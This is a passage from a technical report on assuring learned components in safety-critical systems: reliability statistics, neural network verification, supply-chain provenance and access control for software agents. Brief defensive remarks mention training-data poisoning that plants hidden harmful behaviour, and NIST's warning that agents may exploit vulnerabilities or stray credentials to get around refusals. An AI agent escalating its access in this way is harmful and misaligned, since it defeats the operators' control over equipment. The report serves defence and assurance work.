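Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing method could validate the highest levels of reliability in complex software, even by combining several kinds of evidence. Lower levels are still worth measuring. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial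 safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, although its drafters recognised that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

For a learned component, the practical approach is to set a limit on its failure rate that tests can demonstrate, and to reduce the remaining risk elsewhere in the system, for example with a runtime monitor. Fleets in service accumulate hours much faster than test programmes, so crash rates from driverless cars are useful evidence, but they are available only after a service has been permitted.

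### What prior belief can add

The 3/p rule ignores everything an assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes it. The assessor starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. The choice of prior can matter a great deal. Suppose an assessor treats every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally plausible and then sees $t$ hours without a failure. The probability that the component survives another $s$ hours is

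$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda (t+s)}\,d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

Setting $s = t$ gives one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this assessor can offer only even odds on the next 1,000.

Few assessors could defend a complete prior, which assigns a plausibility to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit those beliefs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method and cites later uses for autonomous vehicles. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor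 specifies more of the prior.

A simple case shows what the assessor has to assume. Suppose the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $p_0$, and wants confidence that it is no higher than a looser limit $b$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $p_0$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ trials without failure, the confidence is

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-p_0)^n}{\theta(1-p_0)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

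Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 trials, and an assessor has some prior confidence that the true rate is no higher than one in 100,000. If that prior confidence is 90 percent, the assessor needs about 8,300 trials to reach 95 percent confidence that the rate is within the limit. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about 33,000 trials, and one who starts at 10 percent needs about 57,000.

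If $p_0$ equals $b$, the powers cancel and $C$ stays at $\theta$ however long the test runs. The assessor therefore needs a reason before testing to think the component may be better than required. Even with such a reason, the strictest limits take impractically long to demonstrate. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the component fails at most once in ten billion hours still needs about 830 million hours of testing to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

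Dependence between tests makes reliability even harder to demonstrate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, if the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence eventually falls as failure-free runs accumulate. This is because a mediocre system would also produce a long run of successes if each test nearly repeated the one before. The paper recommends gathering enough other evidence before starting operational tests.

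For conventional software, that evidence might be the record of similar programs from the same development process, but learned components have hardly any such record. Even in established fields, a confident prior deserves suspicion. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses showing that accidents are improbable enough "are so often wrong".

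### Bounds on generalisation

A bound on generalisation is a mathematical guarantee about errors on new inputs, calculated from the training results. One of the simplest bounds holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of independent training examples and $N$ the number of models that training could produce. A network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each can take $2^{416{,}000}$ forms, so $\ln N$ is about 288,000. With a million training examples, the bound allows the true error to exceed the training error by up to 38 percentage points. Reducing that gap to one in 10,000 would take about 14 trillion examples. For a network with 138 million weights and the same million examples, the square root is about 39, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

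The bound is loose because it has to hold for every network that training might have produced, including any that only memorised the examples. Large networks can do this even when the labels are assigned at random. Newer bounds use how far training moved the weights, or how much the trained network can be compressed, instead of the number of weights. These bounds are informative for some networks, but they do not establish failure rates as low as a safety case typically needs.

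A separate test set avoids the problem because the model is fixed before the test begins, so $N$ is 1 and the size of the network doesn't matter. For now, the 3/p rule on fresh data gives developers a stronger claim than a bound calculated from training. Both assume that future inputs follow the same distribution as the data. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) includes generalisation in the evidence for certification, but leaves open how much evidence each level of criticality requires.

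### Proving a property for every input in a region

Testing checks a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification covers every input in a stated region. An engineer writes a property, such as "whenever the intruder is within this range of distances and angles, the network advises a turn away from it". A program called a solver then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. The solver may find one, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time without an answer.

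Proof is difficult because many of the units inside a network output the larger of their input and zero. A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units. Solvers avoid checking each combination by calculating bounds on groups of combinations.

A tiny network shows how. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

The property is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a solver that bounds them separately can show only that $y$ is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the property. The solver then splits the region at zero. The second term is zero when $x$ is positive, and the first is zero when $x$ is negative, so $y$ is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the property. Leading tools repeat this cycle of bounding and splitting, often on graphics processors.

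*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how engineers at Collins Aerospace used the solver Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision avoidance network. They confirmed that, as expected, the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Testing could have missed that case if nobody had thought to include it.

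Cofer considers assurance feasible up to level A for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, provided developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour, for example by formal proof. Cofer excludes networks that process images. EASA does not currently go as high as level A.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition tests these tools on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks. Parameters are a network's weights and added constants.

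| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Camera-based taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
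| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

When researchers first studied the collision avoidance problems, some took days to solve and attempts at others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGG16, has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as a collision avoidance network, and the winner proved every property of it. But the winner did not solve 77 of the 200 problems on transformers that have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of their images correctly. Nobody proved any of the traffic sign properties, and for most of them the winner found a small change to the image that altered the network's answer.

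A verifier is also software and can be wrong. The competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code.

Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, so a false one wastes only time, but a false proof could go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the competition's winner. However, the benchmark could hardly expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. An assessor should therefore ask for confirmation from a second tool, or for a proof that a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such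 checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

Many verification methods also assume that the network's arithmetic is exact, but computers round their results. A proof about the trained model may therefore not hold for the version on the aircraft's computer, especially if that version stores its weights less precisely.

### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. The engineer takes one image, allows each pixel to change by a small amount, and checks whether this can change the network's answer. If the network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, a successful proof shows only that it makes the same mistake on every image within those limits.

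The regions are also very small. For the transformers, each pixel may change by one brightness level out of 255. If the camera moves enough to shift a black-and-white sign by one pixel, the pixels along the sign's edges change by far more than one level, and the proof no longer applies. Another benchmark in the competition models camera movement, but some of its movements are only a hundredth of a millimetre.

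Proofs can cover larger regions, but the networks are then less accurate and fewer of their answers can be proved. One network in the competition classifies 57 percent of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer is correct and stable for 35 percent when each pixel may change by up to eight levels. For changes of up to two levels, a similar network classifies 84 percent correctly, with proof for 66 percent.

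The deeper obstacle is that nobody can define "the image shows a runway" in terms of pixels, whereas "the intruder is 2,000 metres ahead" refers directly to numbers that a collision avoidance network receives. The taxiing benchmark avoids this problem by attaching an image generator to the controller, so that the inputs become the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The solver can then cover whole ranges of positions. But the proof applies to the generated images, and someone still has to show that a real camera would produce the same ones.

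### Robustness tests

Robustness tests cover larger and more realistic changes than proofs can, such as blur, glare, rain or a dirty lens. The tester raises the severity in steps and measures the error rate at each step. The range of severities should be based on the operating domain. If vibration in the aircraft can blur an image by up to four pixels, the test should go beyond four so that the developers can see whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply just past the limit. Cofer compares test inputs near the edge of the domain to the abnormal inputs that conventional airborne software must handle.

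Testing with random changes to an image measures the average error rate at each severity. To find the worst case, testers use an attack, a search that repeatedly alters the image in the direction that most increases the error. Attacks need little computation and find many faults. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately simple tool that relied on an attack found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182. On a benchmark whose designers had hidden the counterexamples from such attacks, however, the simple tool found none and the winner found 45, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no counterexample exists.

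### When to trust a simulator

A million simulated landings are evidence about simulated runways, not real ones. Let $R$ be a failure on a real scene and $S$ a failure on its simulated copy. Then

$$\Pr(R) \le \Pr(S) + \Pr(R \text{ and not } S).$$

The last term is the rate of real failures that the simulator does not reproduce. Developers can estimate it from the same paired scenes they use to check synthetic images.

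Suppose the network completes 3 million simulated landings without a failure, which supports a simulated failure rate below one in a million. Engineers also compare 3,000 real landings with their simulated copies and find no hidden failures. By the 3/p rule, the hidden failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, and so could the real failure rate. Running a thousand times more simulations would barely lower this upper limit on the real rate, whereas comparing ten times more real landings would lower it about tenfold.

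The matched scenes have to include the conditions for which the developers rely on the simulator. Agreement in clear weather is weak evidence that the simulator accurately reproduces glare on a wet runway. Realistic-looking images are not enough, because a network may react to textures that people don't notice. The developers need to repeat the comparison if someone changes the simulator's graphics or camera model.

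Simulators are easier to trust when the inputs are distances, speeds and angles, which the equations of motion predict well. Even a simulator that gives unreliable estimates of failure rates is useful for finding faults, because engineers can try to reproduce each simulated failure with real equipment.

### Estimating performance in each situation

A single failure rate, even a carefully measured one, can hide a dangerous condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate performance separately for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn or dusk. They tested an object detector on 10,000 street images and counted how many of the people it found.

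| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 |

The estimates start from a weak prior, equivalent to having already seen one person found and one missed. For fog, this gives (5 + 1) ÷ (22 + 2) = 0.25. The prior hardly affects the result for clear days, but changing it from pessimistic to optimistic moves the estimate for fog from 0.22 to 0.28. The data contain only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, so the estimate of 0.33 comes with a warning that it rests on almost no evidence.

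Under Herd and colleagues' model, the share of people detected in fog at dawn or dusk lies between about 0.10 and 0.44 with 95 percent probability, well below the figure for clear days. This supports a stronger conclusion than theirs, which is mainly that the situation needs more data. The main reason for caution is that the 22 people may come from only a few images, so they may not be independent trials. Until there are more data, the sensible response is to keep the detector out of such conditions or not to rely on it there.

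The method counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly in front of the car, so these shares are not rates of dangerous failure. It also relies on conditions being labelled correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The method gives old results full weight even if the detector's performance has since changed.

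Separate estimates also multiply the amount of testing. If the airport sign reader's domain is divided into 2,592 cells, as in the earlier example, demonstrating a failure rate of one in 1,000 in every cell would take about 7.8 million independent trials without a failure. Developers can merge cells to reduce that number, but only where they have evidence that the component fails equally often in each.

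## Tracing data, models and tools through the supply chain

Test results and proofs apply only to the model the developers examined, so an auditor must be able to trace which data, code, base model, settings and tools produced the exact file now in use, and who vouches for each. The record of this information is called the file's provenance.

### How aviation tracks software and parts

Under DO-178C, airborne software developers keep this record through configuration management. They give every requirement, source file and test an identifier and a version, and nobody may change an approved version without a recorded review. Each release comes with a list of its files, with instructions for rebuilding the program from them, and a list of the compiler and other tools. With both lists and the archived files, an engineer can produce the same program years later.

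EASA's machine learning guidance includes configuration management, but a trained network is harder to rebuild than conventional software. Training usually starts from random numbers, and processors working in parallel may add up results in a different order each time. A second run with the same data and settings can therefore produce slightly different weights. Developers have to archive the trained weights, and an auditor can't always confirm the record by repeating the training.

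Aviation relies on authorised release certificates for physical parts. An approved organisation signs one to state that a new part conforms to its approved design, or that the organisation has properly carried out work on a used part. Buyers also have to control their suppliers, typically by approving each one, auditing its quality system and inspecting deliveries.

### When a tool needs qualification

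A faulty tool can put an error into the product or hide one that is already there. If a tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C requires developers to qualify it, which means showing that it works well enough for its intended use. There are five tool qualification levels, and level 1 is the strictest. The examples in the table apply the standard's criteria to learned components.

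| Possible effect of a tool error | Example | Level if the software is DAL A / B / C / D |
|---|---|---|
| Puts an error into the airborne software | Converter that prepares a network for the aircraft's computer | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 |
| Misses an error, after developers dropped other work because of the tool's result | Solver whose proof replaces some tests | 4 / 4 / 5 / 5 |
| Misses an error, with no other work dropped | Script that compares outputs with labels | 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 |

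Developers can avoid qualifying the converter by repeating the tests on the converted file, which EASA expects anyway. Similarly, they can check a solver's proof with a second solver or a separate proof checker.

Training software resembles a compiler, but testing is a weaker reason to leave it unqualified. Developers rarely qualify compilers because they test the compiled program against its requirements and measure code coverage. They can also test a trained network's outputs, but code coverage is uninformative for a network.

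### The AOG Technics forgeries

Release certificates are only as reliable as the checks on them. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes how Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, director of the British parts trader AOG Technics, evaded those checks from January 2019 to July 2023. In that time, the company sold over 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine.

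Zamora altered genuine certificates on a home computer and created false shipping memos to suggest that the parts came directly from manufacturers such as Safran. Customers also received emails and documents in the names of sales and quality managers who did not exist. According to Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence*, the certificates described parts as new or overhauled when they were not.

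The fraud ended after an airline asked Safran whether one part was authentic, and Safran found that the certificate was fake. British, American and European regulators issued alerts covering all AOG parts, and airlines grounded aircraft. The parts had sold for £6.9 million, or about £115 each, but estimated losses to airlines and manufacturers exceeded £39.3 million. In February 2026, a court sentenced Zamora to four years and eight months in prison.

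The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures conviction in international aircraft fraud* reports that AOG's customers included airlines, maintenance firms and engine parts suppliers. These companies handle such certificates routinely, but a well-made forgery looks like a complete record, and only a check with the supposed issuer could expose it. Nothing physically linked a certificate to its part either, so a genuine certificate could accompany the wrong part.

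### Hashes and signatures

Software makes that connection easier to establish. A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from the entire contents of a file, so changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash. The common algorithm SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Finding a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash would take about $2^{256}$ attempts, far beyond any computer.

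A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not who made them. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem because the producer signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The user still has to know which producer to expect, because an attacker can also produce a valid signature with their own key.

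Models often consist of several files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of them with one signature:

1. The producer's software calculates a hash for each file, including weights and configuration files.
2. It puts the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The producer signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged.
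4. The user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity.
5. It recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

Signing only the weights would be risky. A camera model's configuration file may specify how to scale the brightness of each pixel. If someone changed that file, the weights would still match their hash, but the network would receive the wrong inputs.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication. Users should check the signature again just before loading the model into memory. Fine-tuning or converting a model changes its files, so the result needs a new signature and a link to the model it came from. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue.

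### Recording how a model was made

Signing a finished model "cannot answer every question" that users have about it (Google, 2023). For example, a signature does not show how the producer made the model. A build attestation provides some of this information. It is a signed statement that a particular process produced a file with a particular hash from listed inputs. For a learned component, the process is a training run, and the inputs are the data, code, settings and any base model.

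An attestation is worth little if the person who trained the model can write anything in it. Google proposed applying SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, to machine learning. The levels of SLSA's *Build* track depend on how hard the attestation is to falsify.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of who built the file, by what process and from what main input | Catches mistakes, but is "trivial to bypass or forge" |
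| 2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the record | Detects tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the user's build steps | Resists tampering during the build, including by insiders |

Level 3 is meant to resist attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, where attackers compromised the build system and inserted malicious code into each build. The company then signed those builds, so customers who checked the signatures found nothing wrong.

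An engineer who trains a network on a workstation and fills in the record by hand reaches level 1 at most. Higher levels are harder to reach for long training runs, because engineers may restart a run or adjust its settings partway through. The service has to record each intervention, or the attestation will not accurately describe the run.

A file's SLSA level also does not depend on the levels of its inputs. A developer could use a level 3 service to fine-tune an unsigned model from an unknown source, and the result would still qualify for level 3. An auditor therefore has to ask separately for the levels of the base model and any model it came from.

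### Bills of materials

While an attestation describes a single step, a bill of materials lists components and their relationships in machine-readable form. The current baseline for software is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency published in July with 17 partner organisations. Its elements include each component's name, version, producer and hash. If information is missing, the SBOM's author must state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld.

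CISA also offers a useful test of completeness. If a component with a reported vulnerability isn't on the list, the recipient should be able to conclude that the software is unaffected. An ordinary software list can't meet this test for training data, because CISA's baseline lets developers leave out files that are not code, including every dataset.

CISA refers readers to separate guidance on AI, published in May by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). It proposes 50 voluntary elements in seven groups, including hashes for models and datasets. An entry on a dataset's provenance can cover its sources, collection, processing and labelling. The working group warns that the list improves security only when organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

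Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that the G7 guidance's voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for organisations to fill in consistently. A more serious weakness for tracing faults is that the guidance puts a model's ancestry inside a general description that also covers its capabilities and limitations, where software can't search for it reliably. Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter list that gives ancestry its own entry. They leave the history of data processing for later because nobody has defined it well enough to standardise. Developers of safety-critical systems can't wait for a standard, because a labelling or cleaning step may introduce a dangerous error.

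The two main file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already express the necessary links. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that SPDX 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets in April 2024. SPDX's relationship types include "trained on" and "tested on". CycloneDX can list a model's datasets and, in a separate field, the components the model came from. Either format is adequate if the developer fills in these links and uses hashes to identify the files.

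Software can generate much of the list. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that extracts records from a training system and uses a language model to help turn them into an SPDX document. The tool has not yet been tested on real training systems. Hashes and version numbers should come directly from the training system, because a language model could invent a plausible value where a record is missing one.

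### Tracing a dataset fault to vehicles

Suppose a carmaker downloads a general image model and fine-tunes it to detect pedestrians. All names and numbers in this example are invented. The bill of materials for version 4.0 of the detector contains these entries, each with a hash:

| Item | Version | Who vouches for it | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image model | 2.1 | Publisher, by signature | Training data withheld |
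| Daytime road images | 5 | Carmaker's data team | None |
| Night road images | 3 | Outside supplier, by signed statement | Some camera settings unknown |
| Training code and settings | 118 | Carmaker's software team | None |
| Training software | 2.9 | Its publisher, by signature | Not qualified |
| Trained detector | 4.0 | Training service, by attestation | None |
| Conversion tool | 1.6 | Tool vendor | Not qualified; tests repeated on its output |
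| File installed in vehicles | 4.0-V | Build service, by attestation | None |
| Verification images | 7 | Independent test team | None |

Eight months after release, the supplier of the night images reports a fault in version 3 of its dataset. A script had deleted the labels of pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars, so the detector may have learned to ignore pedestrians in that position. The carmaker has 120,000 vehicles on the road, which between them run four versions of the detector.

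| Detector | Night images used | Training started from | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Version 2 | Base image model | 45,000 |
| 4.0 | Version 3 | Base image model | 38,000 |
| 4.1 | Version 3 | Base image model | 27,000 |
| 5.0 | Version 4, labelled afresh | Detector 4.1 | 10,000 |

A search for detectors trained directly on the faulty images finds versions 4.0 and 4.1, which are installed in 65,000 vehicles. But version 5.0 started from the weights of 4.1 and may have inherited the same behaviour. Including it raises the total to 75,000. Without any record, the carmaker would have to treat all 120,000 vehicles as suspect.

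The engineers should also search for tests that used faulty labels. If the same script processed the verification images, the tests would not have counted a missed hidden pedestrian as an error. The results for version 3.2 would then be in doubt, even though its training data were sound. The carmaker would need to correct the labels and recalculate the scores before relying on that version.

The carmaker needs a record of the file installed in each vehicle to turn the list of detectors into a list of vehicles. A hash reported by the vehicle's computer is better evidence than a record of updates sent, because an update may have failed. For aircraft, the same search would produce a list of serial numbers.

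The search identifies vehicles that may have the problem. Engineers still have to test each affected detector on correctly labelled images of hidden pedestrians to measure how often it misses them, then decide whether to restrict or replace it.

### Why a signed model can still be unsafe

Every signature in the example was valid while the faulty detector was in use. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness, which depend on the data and training. A producer can sign a statement that a model scored 98 percent on a test, but the signature shows only who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. CISA similarly says that a signature on a bill of materials does not establish that the list is accurate or complete.

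The Coalition for Secure AI says users can respond to false claims by no longer trusting the producer who made them. This is a weak safety measure because someone has to discover the falsehood first. AOG's customers trusted the company for more than four years. For important claims, an integrator should therefore check a sample independently, for example by relabelling some of the images or repeating a reported test.

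Deliberate tampering is harder to find than an accidental labelling error. Recent research indicates that a small number of altered training examples can give a model hidden harmful behaviour that ordinary tests may not reveal. Provenance records can help narrow down where those examples came from and which models used them, but only after someone suspects a problem and starts searching.

### When a supplier withholds its training data

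The carmaker's list includes a base model whose publisher will not disclose its training data. Friedman and Leiserson report that many of the largest commercial developers treat this information as a trade secret, and recommend keeping the entry and marking it as a known unknown so that the system's assessors can see the gap.

The integrator can then make narrower requests. Friedman and Leiserson suggest asking for attestations, certifications or third-party assessments that the data meet specific requirements. For a pedestrian detector, the integrator could ask for an independent assessor to examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and report the labelling error rate and the range of lighting conditions. A general statement that the supplier follows good data practices would be much less useful because nobody could test it.

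The contract should also specify the exact version by hash, prohibit substitutions without notice, and require the supplier to report any data fault it discovers. If the integrator later learns that a public dataset is defective, the supplier should have to say within a set time whether it used it. An integrator who can't see the data has no other way to run the search in the worked example.

Testing needs care because the integrator can't tell whether the base model was trained on the test images. The risk is especially high with public test sets. Images that the integrator records after the base model's release can't have been in its training data. Testing on enough such images from the operating domain can support a claim about the detector's failure rate, even without access to the supplier's data.

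Such a test can't replace all the missing evidence, because testing alone can't demonstrate the failure rates required for the most severe hazards. The integrator also can't show that the base model's data meet EASA's learning assurance objectives for data management. If the supplier won't give even an independent assessor access, the integrator should use the model only where a modest, measured failure rate is acceptable or where the rest of the system can contain its errors. For other uses, it needs a base model with documented data or has to train its own.

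## Controlling access and keeping audit records in shared systems

Test results and provenance records describe a component as it was when developers assessed it. Even if every test was sound, this evidence no longer applies if someone replaces the running model, feeds it false readings or lets it control equipment it previously only gave advice about. A safety case therefore has to include security.

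In a hypothetical electricity control room run by the grid operator, one company supplies a learned component that forecasts the load on each transmission line. Two other companies own large batteries, and each uses a software agent (a program that decides and acts with little supervision) to charge or discharge them. A fourth company maintains equipment remotely.

The safety case for the forecaster rests on its measured accuracy and on an operator who reviews each forecast before acting. It must also include claims that the running model is the one that was tested, that its input readings are genuine and that it can still only advise. If an engineer lets the forecaster open circuit breakers, its forecasts are as accurate as before, but the safety case can no longer rely on the operator's review.

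Statistical testing can't account for attacks because it assumes that future inputs will follow the operating profile. An attacker who finds one input that makes a model fail can use it repeatedly, however rare that input is in normal service.

In December 2015, attackers used stolen credentials to open breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. In 2017, attackers used the Trisis malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers are the industrial counterpart of a machine learning system's runtime monitor and fallback. A developer who relies on a monitor must therefore show that nobody can change its limits without being detected.

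CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many American incidents, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The agents made attacks faster and more numerous but exploited the same weaknesses as before, so ordinary access control still matters. Isolation also needs checking, because several test environments that AI developers thought were isolated in 2026 were not. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the voluntary American guidance on securing these environments.

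### Giving each actor an identity and limited authority

Access control starts with a separate identity for every person, device, service and software agent. In the control room, each agent holds a private key, and the grid operator issues a certificate that links the matching public key to a name such as "battery agent 2, company B". When the agent connects, a gateway sends it a random number, the agent signs the number, and the gateway checks the signature. Someone who records this exchange can't reuse it to connect, as they could with a copied password or fixed access key.

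NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly share their own login details with agents, so the logs can't show whether the person or the agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

Many older devices can't check users' identities. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) says that most networks of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, run without authentication or encryption. It recommends a jump host, a hardened entry computer that checks remote users before they can reach such devices.

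The grid operator then grants each identity the least authority that its work requires.

| Identity | May read | May do | Authority lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | Line currents, weather | Display forecasts | Until the next model version |
| Each battery agent | Its own battery, spare capacity on its line | Change its battery's output by up to 10 megawatts (MW) per command | 15 minutes, renewable |
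| Maintenance engineer | One substation | Change settings on named equipment | The booked repair period |
| Control room operator | The whole region | Command equipment, disconnect agents | One shift |

The gateway has to enforce these limits, because a fault or attack that changes an agent's behaviour can also make it ignore limits written into its instructions.

A limit on each command is also too weak, because an agent that sends six 10 MW commands in a minute can shift 60 MW. The agent needs a limit on its total output as well, but even that may fail in a shared system. Suppose two companies each run a battery agent on a line with 50 MW to spare, and each agent may add up to 40 MW. Both agents can stay within their limits and still overload the line by 30 MW. Neither company can see the other's plans, so the grid operator must divide the 50 MW between them or make the gateway check the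 combined total.

### Separating duties and ending authority

No single person or program should be able to train a model, approve it, deploy it and use it to command equipment. The supplier of the control room's forecaster trains a new version but can't install it. A safety engineer at the grid operator reviews the evidence and signs the approved file, as described earlier. A different engineer runs the installation service, which accepts only files with that signature. The running component can't change its own files, permissions or records.

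This separation protects against a dishonest employee and against a single stolen credential. Like redundant channels, it protects much less if both accounts share a weakness, such as a single login server. CISA advises against directly connecting the identity systems of office computers and operational technology, because attackers have used shared credentials to move between them.

Credentials should also be short-lived and have narrow permissions, as NIST recommends, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. An attacker can still do damage in fifteen minutes, so the gateway should check a list of revoked credentials before it accepts each command.

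Revoking an agent's authority stops new commands but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent has already told a battery to discharge at 40 MW, the battery may keep discharging. Each command should therefore expire unless the agent renews it, and engineers have to check that the system is safe after a command expires. Suddenly cutting the discharge to zero could overload another line, so a gradual reduction may be better.

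### Emergency access

Strict access control can itself cause an accident. During a storm, the login server may be down just when an operator has to open a breaker outside their usual area. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests "break-glass" accounts, named after the glass over a fire alarm. A typical design works as follows:

1. The organisation decides in advance which emergencies justify the account and which commands it permits.
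2. Staff keep the credential sealed in the control room, and it works without the network or the login server.
3. Opening it alerts a supervisor and starts a recording, but the user doesn't have to wait for approval.
4. The extra authority ends after a set time, such as 30 minutes, unless the user renews it.
5. Someone else reviews the use afterwards and replaces the credential.

The override should change who may act but should not disable the relays that disconnect an overloaded line. Moving the system to a safe state should be easier than returning it to normal. For example, any operator might be allowed to disconnect a battery agent, but reconnecting it would require the usual approval.

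Software agents should not be able to reach the emergency credential. NIST warns that an agent may exploit vulnerabilities or stray credentials to get more access, so an agent could respond to an ordinary refusal by trying to get around it.

Requiring a person to approve every command is a poor substitute for limits. If two agents each ask for approval every two minutes, an operator receives 480 requests in an eight-hour shift. NIST calls the likely result consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" without thinking. Approval is more useful for the few commands that would exceed an agreed threshold.

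### How security standards support the safety case

For aircraft, the main security process is ED-202A, which the American standards body RTCA publishes as DO-326A. Engineers start with the failure conditions in the safety assessment and look for ways someone could deliberately cause them through an electronic connection. They identify entry points, describe possible attacks, add protections and test whether they work. In the runway alignment system, one entry point could be the maintenance laptop that loads new network weights. Misleading output from that system is catastrophic, so the laptop connection would need very strong protection.

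ED-202A covers aircraft, while the European Part-IS rules cover organisations. Part-IS requires an information security management system aligned with aviation safety, according to Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity EASA Part-IS Sets New Information Security Obligations* (2026). The rules have applied in full since 22 February 2026, and Papageorgiou (2026), in *Part-IS is now fully applicable*, lists air operators, maintenance organisations and air traffic service providers among the organisations covered. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) sets separate requirements for risk assessment, incidents, contractors, staff and records. An air traffic service with several suppliers also has to identify the connections through which a weakness in one organisation could expose another.

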